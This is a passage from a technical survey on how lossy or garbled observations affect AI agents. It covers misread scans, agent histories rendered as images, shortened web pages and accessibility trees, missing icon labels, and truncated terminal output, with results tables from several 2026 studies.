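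None of these transcription, question-answering and extraction experiments tested an agent. Each system received a fixed image or text and answered once. It couldn't zoom in, look for a second copy of the document or check whether the items on a receipt added up to the total.

### Misread digits in an agent's work

*TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) tested ten agents on questions about an archive of scanned financial records. Misread digits caused 36% of failures, more than any other problem, and more than a quarter of the wrong numbers differed from the right one in a single digit. A language model assigned the causes, and a second check agreed with it on 93% of a sample. Misreadings affected 7% of answers on clear scans and 56% on very blurry ones. The researchers didn't add the blur, so the blurry documents may also have been harder in other ways.

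Asking several agents doesn't reliably correct such errors. Another agent gave the same wrong number in 62% of cases. Agents solved 68 of the tasks in at least one attempt, but a majority vote would have solved at most 50.

Reading the same text again doesn't help much. When the reader in *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* misread the same piece of text in two runs, the two misreadings were identical in 98.9% of cases, compared with 45.6% for random errors at the same rate. Making the model's output more random also did little, and 84.6% of the misread elements were still wrong. A test that adds fresh random errors at every step therefore gives an agent chances to recover that a real screen reader wouldn't.

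### An agent's history as images

Some developers convert an agent's past observations from text into images to save money. A language model processes its whole history again at each step, and the cost grows with the number of tokens. An image of a page of text can take fewer tokens than the text itself. Comparing the two formats also provides a controlled experiment on reading errors, because the task and the true state stay the same.

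*TraceLite* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-Luna as a coding agent on 50 tasks that involved fixing reported faults in real Python projects. A fix counted if it passed the project's tests. The study compared giving the agent every observation as ordinary text with giving it every observation as an image, at two image sizes. Fourfold compression means that an image takes a quarter as many tokens as its text.

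| Observations | Issues resolved | Average steps | Average input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 45 (90%) | 12.6 | 187,515 |
| Images, no compression | 37 (74%) | 17.9 | 309,458 |
| Images, fourfold compression | 29 (58%) | 20.3 | 195,415 |

The drop to 58% is about 3.6 times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The drop to 74% is less certain, at about 2.1 standard errors. The compressed images didn't save tokens overall, because the agent needed more steps and each step added to the history.

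The agent's model could transcribe these images fairly well. When Xiao and colleagues had it copy out 126 observations, it got more than 95% of the characters right at fourfold compression, and accuracy fell sharply only beyond sevenfold, to 58% at tenfold. The agent therefore lost about a third of its successes at a character error rate of a few per cent. Small errors matter in coding because a file path with one wrong letter usually doesn't match any file. If a model reads each character correctly 99% of the time, independently, it gets a 40-character path entirely right only 67% of the time.

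Xiao and colleagues' method, TraceLite, keeps the last three observations as exact text and turns only older ones into images. The agent's next command usually depends on what it has just received, such as the line number in an error message or the code it is about to replace. It needs older observations mostly for their gist, and it can run a command again if it needs the details. TraceLite also deletes repeated lines, and it deletes the contents of all earlier observations once the agent edits the code.

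TraceLite resolved 78.25% of 400 tasks, compared with 78.00% for the full text. It used 33% fewer input tokens and cost 21% less, but the average run grew from 14.7 to 17.5 steps.

A smaller test varied how many recent observations stayed as text. The agent resolved 40 to 42 of 49 issues at every setting from one to five, compared with 41 with full text. With fewer observations kept as text, it apparently still reached its goal but needed more steps. It took 20.7 steps with one text observation, 17.1 with three and 14.6 with five, the same as with full text.

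TraceLite's success doesn't prove that the agent could read the older images. In a test on 100 tasks, the agent resolved 84 issues when everything before the first edit was deleted and no images were used, 79 when older observations became images and nothing was deleted, and 77 with the full text. These differences could be due to chance, but they suggest that the agent often didn't need the old text in any form.

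*When History Is Multimodal* (2026) raises the same question. In its comparison, agents whose text histories were rendered as images had the highest combined accuracy, at 74.2%. Agents that periodically discarded their history came second, only 0.5 points lower.

### Choosing how far to shrink the history

A model can also learn to work with such images. *AgentOCR* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent explores through text, and on questions that require a search engine. Before training on these tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model succeeded on 31.3% of household tasks when its history was given as text and 25.3% when it was given as an image. On the search questions, it scored 17.5% with text and 14.0% with images. After reinforcement learning, both gaps narrowed. The household scores were 81.8% with text and 81.2% with images, and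 the search scores were 41.9% and 40.1%. The text and image agents used different versions of the model, so the remaining differences may not come from the images alone.

Feng and colleagues then shrank the images by fixed amounts. They divided the area of the full-size image by a compression factor *c*, so each side shrank to 1/√*c* of its length. This factor isn't comparable with TraceLite's, which is relative to the number of text tokens. The last two columns show how much of the text agent's success the image agent kept.

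| Factor *c* | Length of each side | Tokens saved compared with text | Household tasks | Search questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 91% | about 55% | 99.5% | 95.0% |
| 2.0 | 71% | about 67% | 87.2% | 66.8% |

Going from 1.2 to 2.0 increases the token savings by only 12 points but greatly reduces success on search questions, which depend on exact names and dates in dense web text. In household tasks, the agent mostly has to know which objects are where, and it can recognise a word like "fridge" from a rough image.

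AgentOCR also lets the agent choose the factor *c* by which its next image is shrunk. During training, the agent earns a small bonus of 0.01 × ln *c* per step, but only if it completes the task. When the bonus applied in every training round, a 3-billion-parameter model learned to shrink its images by an average factor of 4.91, and its success on household tasks fell to 45.3%. When the bonus applied in every fifth round, the model shrank images by an average factor of 1.28 and succeeded on 78.2% of tasks, almost the same as the 78.4% without compression.

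The collapse probably happens because this kind of training compares several attempts at the same task, as in AgentHijack. If all attempts succeed, their rewards differ only in the bonus, and dividing by the standard deviation turns even a tiny difference into a strong signal to compress more.

The learned choice reduced image tokens by 17%, from 458 to 382 per step. It's unclear whether choosing the factor at each step helped, because Feng and colleagues didn't compare it with a constant factor of 1.28. The larger model lost almost no performance on household tasks at a constant 1.2, so a fixed setting might have done just as well.

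## Shortened web pages and incomplete accessibility trees

Developers also shorten observations that are already text. On WorkArena, a set of office tasks on the business platform ServiceNow, the HTML of one page takes 40,000 to 500,000 tokens, and the agent receives a new copy at every step. Early language models couldn't accept inputs that long. Many current ones can, but long pages are slow and expensive to process, and irrelevant material can distract the agent, as the cluttered page source in StressWeb seems to have done.

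Most of a page is irrelevant to any one task. In *Region4Web*, Kwon and Lee (2026) analysed recordings of 2,350 tasks on real websites and found an average of 2,473 elements and a median of six actions per page. It is hard to know in advance which elements the agent will need.

### What each way of shortening can lose

Suppose a user tells an agent: "Book the earliest train that still has seats, and tell me whether I can get my money back." The page contains this HTML:

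```html
<div style="position: fixed; z-index: 99">We use cookies <button>Accept</button></div>
<ul>
  <li class="sold-out">08:15 <button>Select</button></li>
  <li>09:40 <button>Select</button></li>
</ul>
<p>Changes are free online until the day before travel. On the day itself, please call the ticket office. Tickets are non-refundable.</p>
```

The class `sold-out` makes the 08:15 train appear in grey, and the `z-index` value puts the cookie banner on top of the rest of the page. The table shows the original fragment after each of four common ways of shortening is applied separately.

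| Method | What the agent receives | What it can no longer find out |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the part in view, with the last paragraph below the edge of the window | The banner and both trains | Tickets are non-refundable |
| Cut after 150 characters | The banner and the 08:15 train | There is a train at 09:40 |
| Keep only buttons, links and form fields | "Accept", "Select", "Select" | Which button belongs to which train |
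| Replace the HTML with the accessibility tree | All the text and buttons | The 08:15 train is sold out, and the banner lies on top of the page |

The last loss depends on how the site's developers built the page. If they had marked the 08:15 button as disabled instead of only greying it out, the accessibility tree would normally list it as disabled.

Agents often combine several methods. The test software in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) starts from the accessibility tree, then drops elements that are hidden, off-screen or covered, or that lack an identifier the agent could use in an action.

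Accessibility trees also vary in detail. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) prints a rich and a simple version of the tree for the same shop-administration page. The simple version gives only the role and name of the "All Store Views" button, omitting the rich version's note that it opens a menu. It also leaves out an unnamed link that the rich version lists.

### Full HTML compared with the accessibility tree

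*Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether replacing HTML with the accessibility tree still makes sense for recent models. It used 330 WorkArena tasks, ten versions each of 33 task types, such as filtering a list, reading a chart or ordering an item. Agents had up to 15 steps and selected elements by identifier, so they didn't have to aim their clicks.

For GPT-5.1, the accessibility tree averaged 6,720 tokens per step and the HTML 56,653. The HTML also included layout information, such as which elements lie on top of others. The table gives success rates in per cent. Where the researchers varied how much a model reasons before it answers, the labels "more" and "less" show the amount of reasoning.

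| Model | Accessibility tree | HTML | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4 | 67.0 | +14.6 |
| GPT-5.1, more thinking | 55.8 | 73.3 | +17.5 |
| GPT-5.1, less thinking | 49.1 | 57.9 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, more thinking | 45.5 | 56.7 | +11.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, less thinking | 28.5 | 34.5 | +6.0 |
| o3-mini, more thinking | 39.7 | 32.1 | −7.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, more thinking | 46.7 | 38.8 | −7.9 |
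| gpt-oss-120b, less thinking | 33.6 | 24.8 | −8.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b, more thinking | 46.4 | 27.6 | −18.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b, less thinking | 20.0 | 18.2 | −1.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 45.0 | 39.8 | −5.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B Thinking | 33.2 | 26.1 | −7.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B Instruct | 22.7 | 25.5 | +2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.2 | 3.6 | −14.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 1.2 | +1.2 |

HTML helped Claude, GPT-5.1 and Gemini but hurt o3-mini and most of the open models. GPT-5.1's gain of 17.5 points is almost five times its standard error. However, the 330 tasks are of only 33 types, so they provide less independent evidence than 330 unrelated tasks would.

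Enomoto and colleagues also report that smaller models in the same family tend to lose more when given HTML, but the evidence for an effect of size is mixed. With more thinking, gpt-oss-20b lost 18.8 points and gpt-oss-120b lost 7.9. With less thinking, the smaller model lost 1.8 points (a relative drop of 9%) and the larger one lost 8.8 (26%).

More thinking roughly doubled the gain from HTML for GPT-5.1 and Gemini, partly because they performed better in general. As a share of the score with the accessibility tree, the gain rose from 18% to 31% for GPT-5.1 but only from 21% to 25% for Gemini. The increases are also uncertain, at about 1.6 standard errors for GPT-5.1 and 1.0 for Gemini. For gpt-oss-20b, more thinking came with a much larger loss from HTML, so extra thinking doesn't help every model use a long page.

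The main comparison also varied both content and format, because the tree showed structure with indentation and the HTML with tags. Enomoto and colleagues therefore repeated it for some models with both observations in the same format. With tags for both, GPT-5.1's gain fell from 17.5 to 13.3 points. With indentation for both, Gemini's gain fell from 11.2 to 2.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance, and gpt-oss-20b's loss grew from 18.8 to 31.5 points. All the differences kept their direction, but their size depends heavily on the format.

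### Why detail helps some models and not others

The gains from HTML came from a few kinds of task. With more thinking, GPT-5.1 solved about 29 more of the 60 filtering tasks with HTML than with the tree, 22 more of the 60 sorting tasks and 10 more of the 40 chart-reading tasks, but about six fewer of the 50 form-filling tasks. Claude solved 48 more tasks with HTML, 39 of them filtering tasks. With more thinking, gpt-oss-20b solved 37 fewer of the 90 ordering tasks and 18 fewer of the 50 form-filling tasks with HTML. The published breakdowns for the two Qwen Thinking models are unreliable because they don't match the models' overall scores.

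The agents' failed actions offer a partial explanation. In the five model settings that Enomoto and colleagues examined, agents given HTML made fewer clicks on elements covered by another element. The researchers suggest that the models used the `z-index` values to work out which element was on top, but they didn't test this by removing those values from the HTML. However, with the longer input, gpt-oss-20b more often gave identifiers that didn't exist on the page.

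Replacing HTML with the accessibility tree removes detail and also makes the input about eight times shorter, so the results don't establish that losing detail hurts only the models able to use it. A weak model may lose useful evidence and still do better overall because it handles long inputs poorly.

With more thinking, gpt-oss-120b did worse overall with HTML than with the accessibility tree, but it solved about six more filtering tasks and nine more chart-reading tasks. The tree therefore probably left out useful evidence for this model too.

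A model's general ability at these tasks doesn't predict whether HTML will help it. With the accessibility tree and more thinking, gpt-oss-120b and Gemini scored almost the same, but HTML hurt gpt-oss-120b and helped Gemini. HTML helped Gemini even with little thinking, a setting where it solved only 28.5% of tasks using the tree. These results fit better with differences in how well the models handle long inputs.

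A cleaner experiment would add the `z-index` values to the tree, which would barely lengthen it, or replace details in the HTML with neutral text. Adding a screenshot to the tree, which also restores some layout information, raised GPT-5.1's score by only 3.9 points with more thinking.

### Cases where a shorter tree helps

Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues (2026), in *A11y-Compressor*, obtained better results with a shorter observation. They ran Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model, on 358 desktop tasks from OSWorld. Their method rewrites the accessibility tree in three stages:

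1. It finds dialogs that block the rest of the screen and lists them separately.
2. It removes hidden and duplicate elements, shortens long text, and replaces each element's corner position and size with the position of its centre.
3. It groups the elements by region, such as a menu bar or a list of messages.

The rewritten tree used 22% as many tokens as the original, and success rose from 15.6% to 20.7% (from 56 tasks to 74). When Takeshita and colleagues tried each stage alone, the second, which does most of the deleting, left success at 15.6%, so shortening by itself brought no measurable gain. Each of the other stages alone lowered success to 13.4%.

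The deletions may even have caused a few failures. The second stage also supplies centre positions, so the agent has one less calculation to do before each click. Takeshita and colleagues suggest that these positions helped. If so, they may have offset some harm from the deletions.

A task counted as solved if either of two runs succeeded, so the success rate of a single run is uncertain. It could be from 7.8% to 15.6% with the original tree and from 10.4% to 20.7% with the rewritten one. These ranges overlap, so a user who runs each task once might see a smaller gain or none. The difference of 18 tasks is also only about 1.8 standard errors.

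Some of the method's rules can delete evidence. In a long paragraph, the method searches for a word from the user's instruction and keeps 50 characters on either side of the first match. If there is no match, it keeps only the first 100 characters. In the train example, the instruction and the paragraph share only very common words such as "the", which the method ignores, so it would cut the paragraph off in the middle of "office", just before the sentence about refunds.

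Takeshita and colleagues also tested LineRetriever, in which a small language model picks the relevant lines of the accessibility tree. The agent's success rate was 15.1%, slightly lower than with the original tree. On a flight-booking page, the agent didn't learn from the selected lines that a privacy dialog was open, and kept trying to use the controls behind the dialog.

Kwon and Lee shorten the tree in a way the agent can reverse. Their method divides a page into regions, such as a search form or a product card, and a small model describes the purpose of each one. The agent's own model then selects the regions relevant to its task. The agent receives the selected regions in full and the rest as brief descriptions, and can request the complete page at any time.

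On WebArena's 812 tasks, this shortened observations by 43% on average across four models and raised the success rates of all four by 1.7 to 3.0 points, though each gain is within sampling error. Success fell by 0.8 points with one existing agent design and rose by 0.7 points with another.

A smaller test with GPT-5.1 on 165 tasks separates grouping from cutting.

| Observation | Tasks solved | Average tokens per step |
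|---|---|---|
| Original tree | 80 (48.5%) | 5,410 |
| Whole tree, grouped into described regions | 83 (50.3%) | 5,922 |
| Tree shortened by selecting individual elements | 76 (46.1%) | 4,013 |
| Tree shortened by selecting regions | 89 (53.9%) | 3,814 |

The two shortened versions are nearly the same length, but the agent solved 13 more tasks with the one made from regions. The gap is only about 1.4 standard errors, so the evidence is only suggestive. One possible reason for the gap is that the agent can see from the descriptions what is missing. It asked for the complete page in 38% of tasks, which suggests that the first selection often left out something it was looking for.

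### Redundancy and evidence

Shortening an agent's input can remove redundant text or evidence the agent needs to choose the right action. An agent's history of past pages contains a lot of redundancy. Kwon and Lee found that 53% of actions that stayed on the same page changed none of its elements, so most of the next observation repeats the last one.

In *Read More, Think More*, Enomoto and colleagues gave agents their last nine observations, either in full or as a list of changes from step to step. For GPT-5.1, listing only the changes cut the average input from 39,011 to 13,670 tokens. Across nine combinations of model and thinking level, the agents' average success rate was 44.8% with the full history, 44.3% with only the changes and 40.6% with no history.

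To find out which parts of a page are evidence, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents*, deleted parts that an agent had used successfully:

1. During successful runs, the agent reported which parts of the HTML it relied on at each step. A part could be an element's text, its type or one of its attributes.
2. The researchers deleted all of these parts at one step and let the agent continue to the end of the task, twice.
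3. If both runs failed, they searched for a minimal set of parts whose deletion still produced the wrong action.

Only 81 of the 321 steps sampled on WorkArena went on to the third stage. At most of the others, the agent apparently succeeded at least once without the parts it had reported using. The page may have contained the same information elsewhere, or the agent may have found another way to finish.

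The essential evidence was a single part of one element in 80% of 59 WorkArena cases and 71% of 42 cases from WebLINX, a set of recorded website tasks in which the researchers scored only the next action. In one WorkArena case, deleting the `class` attribute of a neighbouring drop-down menu made the agent click the wrong control.

They then tested 32 ways of shortening pages. Methods that more often kept the essential parts had higher success rates, even after allowing for page length. On WorkArena, a pruning program designed to keep such parts retained 18% of the HTML and led to a success rate of 40.9%. A keyword search retained 24% of the HTML but led to a success rate of 12.1%. With the full HTML, the success rate was 48.5%.

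These figures come from 33 tasks with two runs each, but the 28.8-point gap between the two methods is large enough to be convincing (95% confidence interval 13.6 to 45.5). The keyword search ranks elements by the words they share with the task and the agent's earlier actions. It missed a menu option for the date format because the option's text, "dd/MM/yyyy", shares no word with the task.

The pruning program also cut the average time per step from 65.7 to 30.2 seconds. The score was 7.6 points lower than with the full HTML, though this difference could be due to chance. On WebLINX, a smaller drop, from 14.4% to 12.7%, was statistically significant, so even a program trained to keep evidence can lose some of it.

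### Labels missing at the source

An accessibility tree can be missing information even before anyone shortens it. When an element shows no text, such as a magnifying-glass icon, the app's developer has to supply a description, and many don't. The agent may then receive an entry such as `button ""`, which shows that there is a button but not what it does. Such an entry omits information but doesn't falsify it, as a tree that contradicts the screen would.

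*Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) counts missing descriptions in two collections of Android screens that researchers use to train and test agents. Rico, from 2017, contains 66,261 screens. The audit also covered 49,822 screens from AndroidControl, a 2024 collection that includes recordings of people doing tasks.

The audit's rule requires a description for any element that shows no text and is either an image or something the user can operate. The rule exempts embedded web pages, whose contents the tree doesn't show, and elements that only group others. The table gives the percentage of required descriptions that were missing.

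| Elements | Rico, 2017 | AndroidControl, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All that need a description | 82.3 | 42.7 |
| Input controls, such as text fields and switches | 97.8 | 72.8 |
| Images | 90.4 | 41.6 |
| Buttons | 54.7 | 27.7 |
| Tappable images and buttons without text | 66.8 | 37.3 |

The two collections cover different apps and Android versions, so they don't show how labelling has changed over time.

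The shares are upper limits, because the tree doesn't distinguish a meaningful image from a decorative one that needs no description. Two people independently classified the labels of 300 elements as present, missing or unnecessary, and agreed on 93% of them. In 11 of their 20 disagreements, one person classified the label as missing and the other as unnecessary.

An element without a description may also get its name from a nearby label or the grey hint text in an empty field. Counting hint text lowers the share of unnamed input controls from 73% to 69%. Unhelpful descriptions such as "button", about 2% of those in AndroidControl, count as labels, which causes a smaller error in the other direction.

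Missing labels matter most on the elements that a task requires. Among tappable images and buttons without text in the AndroidControl recordings, about 30% of those that people used had no description, compared with 39% of the others on the same screens. Tests built from these recordings may therefore be somewhat easier than everyday use for an agent that relies on the accessibility tree.

The audit didn't run any agents. It found no clear link between labelling and the length of the recorded tasks, but the people who performed those tasks could see the icons.

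In *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026), OpenAI's agent Codex solved 45.2% of Mac tasks in which the key elements had useful accessibility data and 27.8% of those in which the data was missing or unreliable. However, the two groups contain different tasks, and the apps with poor accessibility data include video editors with timelines and previews, which may be harder for other reasons.

Liu and colleagues also gave Codex a tool that combines accessibility data with OCR and screenshots. Its success rate rose by 10.0 percentage points on tasks where the accessibility data was useful and by 5.6 points on tasks where it wasn't. The published percentages suggest that the second group had 36 tasks, so its gain would be only two tasks.

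Results from standard tests may also understate the problem. Kwon and Lee note that accessibility trees are consistently good in WebArena but vary in quality across real websites.

There seems to be no published experiment that reruns the same agent on the same tasks after deleting labels from an accessibility tree or cutting the tree by set amounts. *MCP-Driven Accessibility Tree Standardization for AI-Powered Screen Reader Agents* (2026) describes missing labels as a known confounding factor and proposes measuring how complete trees are, but reports no results.

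The closest substitute is the second study by Enomoto and colleagues, which used HTML. One of its methods kept 10, 50, 100 or 200 randomly chosen elements and their surroundings, so it removed labels along with other content. The researchers also calculated that deleting every `aria-label`, an attribute that holds a description for screen readers, would remove essential evidence in three of the 42 WebLINX cases (7.1%).

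To measure directly how missing descriptions affect an agent, researchers could take well-labelled apps, blank the descriptions of 10%, 30% and 50% of the icons, and plot the agent's success against the share blanked. The same icons would have to stay blank throughout a run, since unlabelled icons in real apps stay unlabelled.

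## Truncated and garbled terminal and tool output

Coding agents work mostly through a command line. Faults can damage a command's output before it reaches the model, and the software often shortens this output deliberately, as it does with HTML.

### Between the program and the agent

A terminal treats some characters as instructions and doesn't display them. An agent usually receives the raw text, so its input can be quite different from what a person sees on the screen.

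| Fault | On a person's screen | What the agent may receive |
|---|---|---|
| Control codes | `ERROR: disk full`, with the first word in red | `[31mERROR[0m: disk full` |
| Progress bar | One line, `Downloading 100%` | `Downloading 1%`, `Downloading 2%` and so on |
| Interleaved streams | `Loading users.csv`, `Loading orders.csv`, `Error: missing column` | `Error: missing column`, `Loading users.csv`, `Loading orders.csv` |
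| Wrong character encoding | `Müller.txt` | `MÃ¼ller.txt` |

A model can usually read past the colour codes, but a search of the saved output for "ERROR: disk full" would find nothing. Progress bars do more harm by making the output long. The program repeatedly overwrites a single line on the screen, but the captured text contains every version of that line. An 80-character bar that redraws ten times a second for two minutes adds 96,000 characters to the output.

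Programs write ordinary output and error messages to two separate streams. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Bash tool*, the software should return both to the model. When the output goes to another program instead of a terminal, many programs hold back ordinary lines until a block is full but send errors immediately. The error then appears above lines the program wrote earlier, and the agent may blame the wrong file.

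When software decodes text with the wrong encoding, `Müller.txt` can appear as `MÃ¼ller.txt`, and an agent that copies the garbled name into its next command gets a "file not found" error. Some software instead replaces every character it can't decode with the same placeholder symbol, which makes `Müller.txt` and `Möller.txt` look identical to the agent.

Nobody seems to have measured how much any of these four faults lowers an agent's success. Researchers have paid more attention to truncation.

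### An error in the missing middle

Coding agents limit how much of each output reaches the model. The table converts characters to tokens at about four to one.

| Agent and type of output | Limit | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, one command | 30,000 characters by default, 150,000 at most | 7,500 to 37,500 |
| Claude Code, one result from an external tool | 25,000 tokens by default | 25,000 |
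| Codex, one tool output | 12,000 tokens in a sample configuration | 12,000 |
| SWE-agent, one observation | 100,000 characters by default | 25,000 |

The limit for Claude Code's commands comes from a third-party reference, brewpirate's *Execution Environment*, and may be out of date. The same reference lists the limit for external tools, which connect through a standard called MCP (Model Context Protocol). The value for Codex comes from OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* and may not be the default. Codex now also accepts a separate limit for each MCP tool, according to Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.152.0 Stable* (2026). SWE-agent is an open research agent for repairing software.

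Suppose an agent builds a program with `make -k`, which carries on after an error. The build prints 1,000 lines averaging 75 characters, or 75,000 characters in all. According to *Environment variables*, a copy of Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code removes the middle of an overlong output. If it keeps equal amounts from both ends, a limit of 30,000 characters leaves roughly the first 200 and the last 200 lines:

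```text
   1  cc -c archive.c -o archive.o
      ...
 200  cc -c cache.c -o cache.o
      [45,000 characters removed]
 801  cc -c socket.c -o socket.o
      ...
1000  make: Target 'all' not remade because of errors.
```

The reason for the failure was in the part that the software removed:

```text
 430  config.c:88:12: error: 'timeout_ms' undeclared
```

The agent learns that the build failed but not why. Because the marker shows that text is missing, the agent can search the output for `error:` or run the build again. Repeating this build is quick, since `make` recompiles only the files that failed. Repeating a test suite could take an hour, and repeating a script that sends invoices would do damage.

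Without the marker, line 801 would seem to follow directly from line 200. The last line would still reveal the failure in this case, but other outputs contain no such clue. If the agent is looking for `config.yaml` in a list of 1,000 files and the software silently drops the middle, the agent may conclude that the file doesn't exist and create a second one. A detector that leaves a cup off its list can mislead an agent in the same way.

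Agents also cut output themselves, for example with `./run_tests.sh | tail -5`, which keeps only the last five lines. By default, the shell then reports whether `tail` succeeded rather than whether the tests passed, so a failed run can look like a success. *Bash tool runtime*, one coding agent's documentation, describes an optional fix that keeps command endings like `| tail -5` from hiding output before the software captures it.

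### How agents respond to a visible cut

The best data on how agents react to truncation come from *TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026), a study of agents' costs. Kumar and Pandey analysed 600 published runs in which agents tried to fix software written in nine programming languages. The runs cover two agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, each with two open models, Qwen3.5-122B and MiniMax-M2.5. They searched every observation for the notices that these agents insert when they cut an output, then classified the agent's next action after each notice.

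They found 518 cuts in 56,164 observations, or 0.92%. Runs averaged about 94 observations, so even at this low rate, 367 of the 600 runs had at least one cut. If the cuts had fallen at random, about 58% of runs would have had at least one, close to the actual 61%. Truncation therefore happened occasionally in most runs rather than constantly in a few.

In 468 cases the notice included advice, such as narrowing the request with the search command `grep -n`, and the agent's next action narrowed the request in 76.9% of them. The other 50 notices contained only a marker, and the agent narrowed its request after 44.0% of them. No agent repeated the same command after its output was cut, and the agent ended the run at that point in only one of the 468 cases with advice.

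The difference of 33 percentage points is about 4.5 times its standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the notices weren't assigned at random. The notice depends on the software that made the cut, and may also depend on the kind of output. If bare markers mostly followed one kind of command and advice mostly followed another, the agents' next actions might have differed even with identical notices. Kumar and Pandey don't break the comparison down by agent, model or command.

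Narrowing a request is also an imperfect sign of recovery. The recordings don't show whether the agent found the missing content, and an agent that moved on may already have had what it needed. After 107 of the cuts with advice, the agent's next action neither narrowed the request nor ended the run, and some of these actions were probably sensible.

The choice of runs may make the agents look better than they are. The dataset was built to train other models and excludes runs that reached the step limit, stopped early or produced no change to the code. Kumar and Pandey point out that this leaves out any run in which an agent kept rereading a long log until its budget ran out. Their search also couldn't find truncation that leaves no notice, so the true rate may be higher than 0.92%.

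A controlled test would stop each run where text was cut, then continue it separately with advice, with only a marker, with no notice and with the full text. Comparing the shares of tasks solved would show how much the advice helps. Until then, adding it is an easy precaution, and Kumar and Pandey recommend that software always indicate a deletion and offer a way to retrieve the text.

Most outputs were far too short to need cutting. Across the four combinations of agent and model, the median length was between 118 and 286 tokens, and the 90th percentile was between 749 and 1,258. Kumar and Pandey attribute this to the agents' tools, which return a short extract of a file or a list of matches instead of the full text. Even Claude Code's default limit would leave more than 90% of these outputs uncut.

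Editing commands, not build logs, were the main source of long text. They produced 52% of all observation tokens because the editor repeats the changed part of the file. Cutting this text is riskier than cutting an installation log because it is the code the agent is working on.

### Rules that learn what to remove

A cut at a fixed length ignores what the text contains. Ren, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Framework for Efficient Terminal Agents via Observational Context Compression*, introduce TACO, which removes text according to rules that a language model writes and revises. A rule has a pattern that identifies the command, such as a package installation, and lists of text to keep and to remove. It also sets how many lines to keep at the beginning and end. TACO works as follows:

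1. Before a task, it takes the 30 highest-ranked rules from a shared pool, and a language model selects and adapts those that suit the task.
2. It passes on any output with an explicit error message unchanged and applies the rules to the rest.
3. When no rule covers an output, the language model writes a new one.
4. If the agent asks for the full output or repeats a command, TACO takes this as a complaint. It stops using the rule for that task and substitutes a more cautious version.
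5. After the task, rules that worked without complaints return to the pool. Their rank depends on their reliability and on how often they have been useful.

In the `make` example, TACO would keep the whole log because it contains the word "error", but an agent's length limit could still cut line 430. TACO might shorten a log that describes a failure without using that word.

One of the paper's examples suggests that compression can mislead. While an agent was installing the statistics program R, TACO reduced 10,071 characters of log to 73. The long version, as printed in the paper, ends with the main R package set up. In the short version, the installation is still waiting and has reached a different package. The two extracts may come from different moments. If they don't, TACO made a nearly finished installation look unfinished. The agent still completed the task.

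Ren and colleagues tested TACO with the model MiniMax-M2.5 on six sets of tasks, including repairing Python projects (SWE-Bench Lite), compiling software (CompileBench), translating C programs into Rust (CRUST-Bench) and varied command-line work (TerminalBench). Each success rate is an average over five runs.

| Benchmark | Success with raw output | Success with TACO | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
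| SWE-Bench Lite | 56.3% | 57.1% | −12.1% |
| CompileBench | 75.0% | 75.0% | −21.6% |
| DevEval | 38.1% | 39.7% | −27.0% |
| CRUST-Bench | 47.0% | 48.1% | −17.5% |
| TerminalBench 1.0 | 42.3% | 45.3% | −21.2% |
| TerminalBench 2.0 | 42.8% | 44.2% | −2.7% |

None of these gains in success reaches two standard errors, even when the standard errors include only variation between runs. There is stronger evidence that TACO doesn't lower overall success, since success rose by 0.4 to 6.0 points in all 12 comparisons across six models on the two versions of TerminalBench. Compression still hurt performance on some tasks. On TerminalBench 2.0, counting each model separately, nine tasks went from mostly solved to mostly failed, while 21 went the other way.

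The comparison also favours TACO because Ren and colleagues first ran it repeatedly on the same benchmark, until the top 30 rules had largely stopped changing. TACO received no information about whether a task had succeeded, but its rules had already adapted to these tasks' output. When the researchers later froze the shared pool of rules and reused it, success stayed about the same, but they used the same benchmark again, so it is uncertain how well the rules work on unfamiliar tasks. The token counts include the calls that write rules, but apparently not the earlier practice rounds.

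With another model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, they compared several ways of shortening the output on TerminalBench 2.0.

| Method | Success | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output | 23.9% | 0% |
| 200 rules written by people | 24.3% | 17.9% |
| Rules written by a language model, then fixed | 19.7% | 7.1% |
| Summary by a language model | 20.3% | 21.3% |
| TACO | 25.9% | 10.8% |

Summaries saved the most tokens, but success was 3.6 points lower than with raw output. A summary can describe an error correctly but leave out the exact path or test name that the next command needs. It's less clear that TACO beats rules written by people. It scored 1.6 points higher but saved fewer tokens, and two of the paper's tables give different figures for how much the same results vary between runs.

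Being able to undo a rule may matter more than how it was created. With DeepSeek-V3.2, TACO raised success from 40.6% to 42.7% and used 18% fewer tokens. When its rules couldn't change during a task, it used 31% fewer tokens, but success fell to 38.9%. The differences are small, but they fit the results for web pages, where an agent did best with a shortened page when it could ask for the rest.

### Changes without a notice

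*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies altered information that carries no warning. It changes four kinds of input, each in three ways. The table shows its examples for a programming task.

| Input | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | How long to keep cached data | An earlier request on another topic | The wrong branch of the code |
| Procedure | A required approval | An obsolete review process | "Merge before test" |
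| Carried-over context | An earlier error report | Discussion of an unrelated project | A setting attributed to the wrong module |
| Description of a tool | A required argument | Several names for one operation | `search-code` for a tool called `search_code` |

None of these changes alters the text that a tool returns while the agent works, so AgentPerturb has no success rates for damaged observations. Its overall results mostly concern instructions and descriptions. Across ten models, average scores fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on 25 professional tasks in banking, consulting and law, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on 25 tasks that use many software tools.

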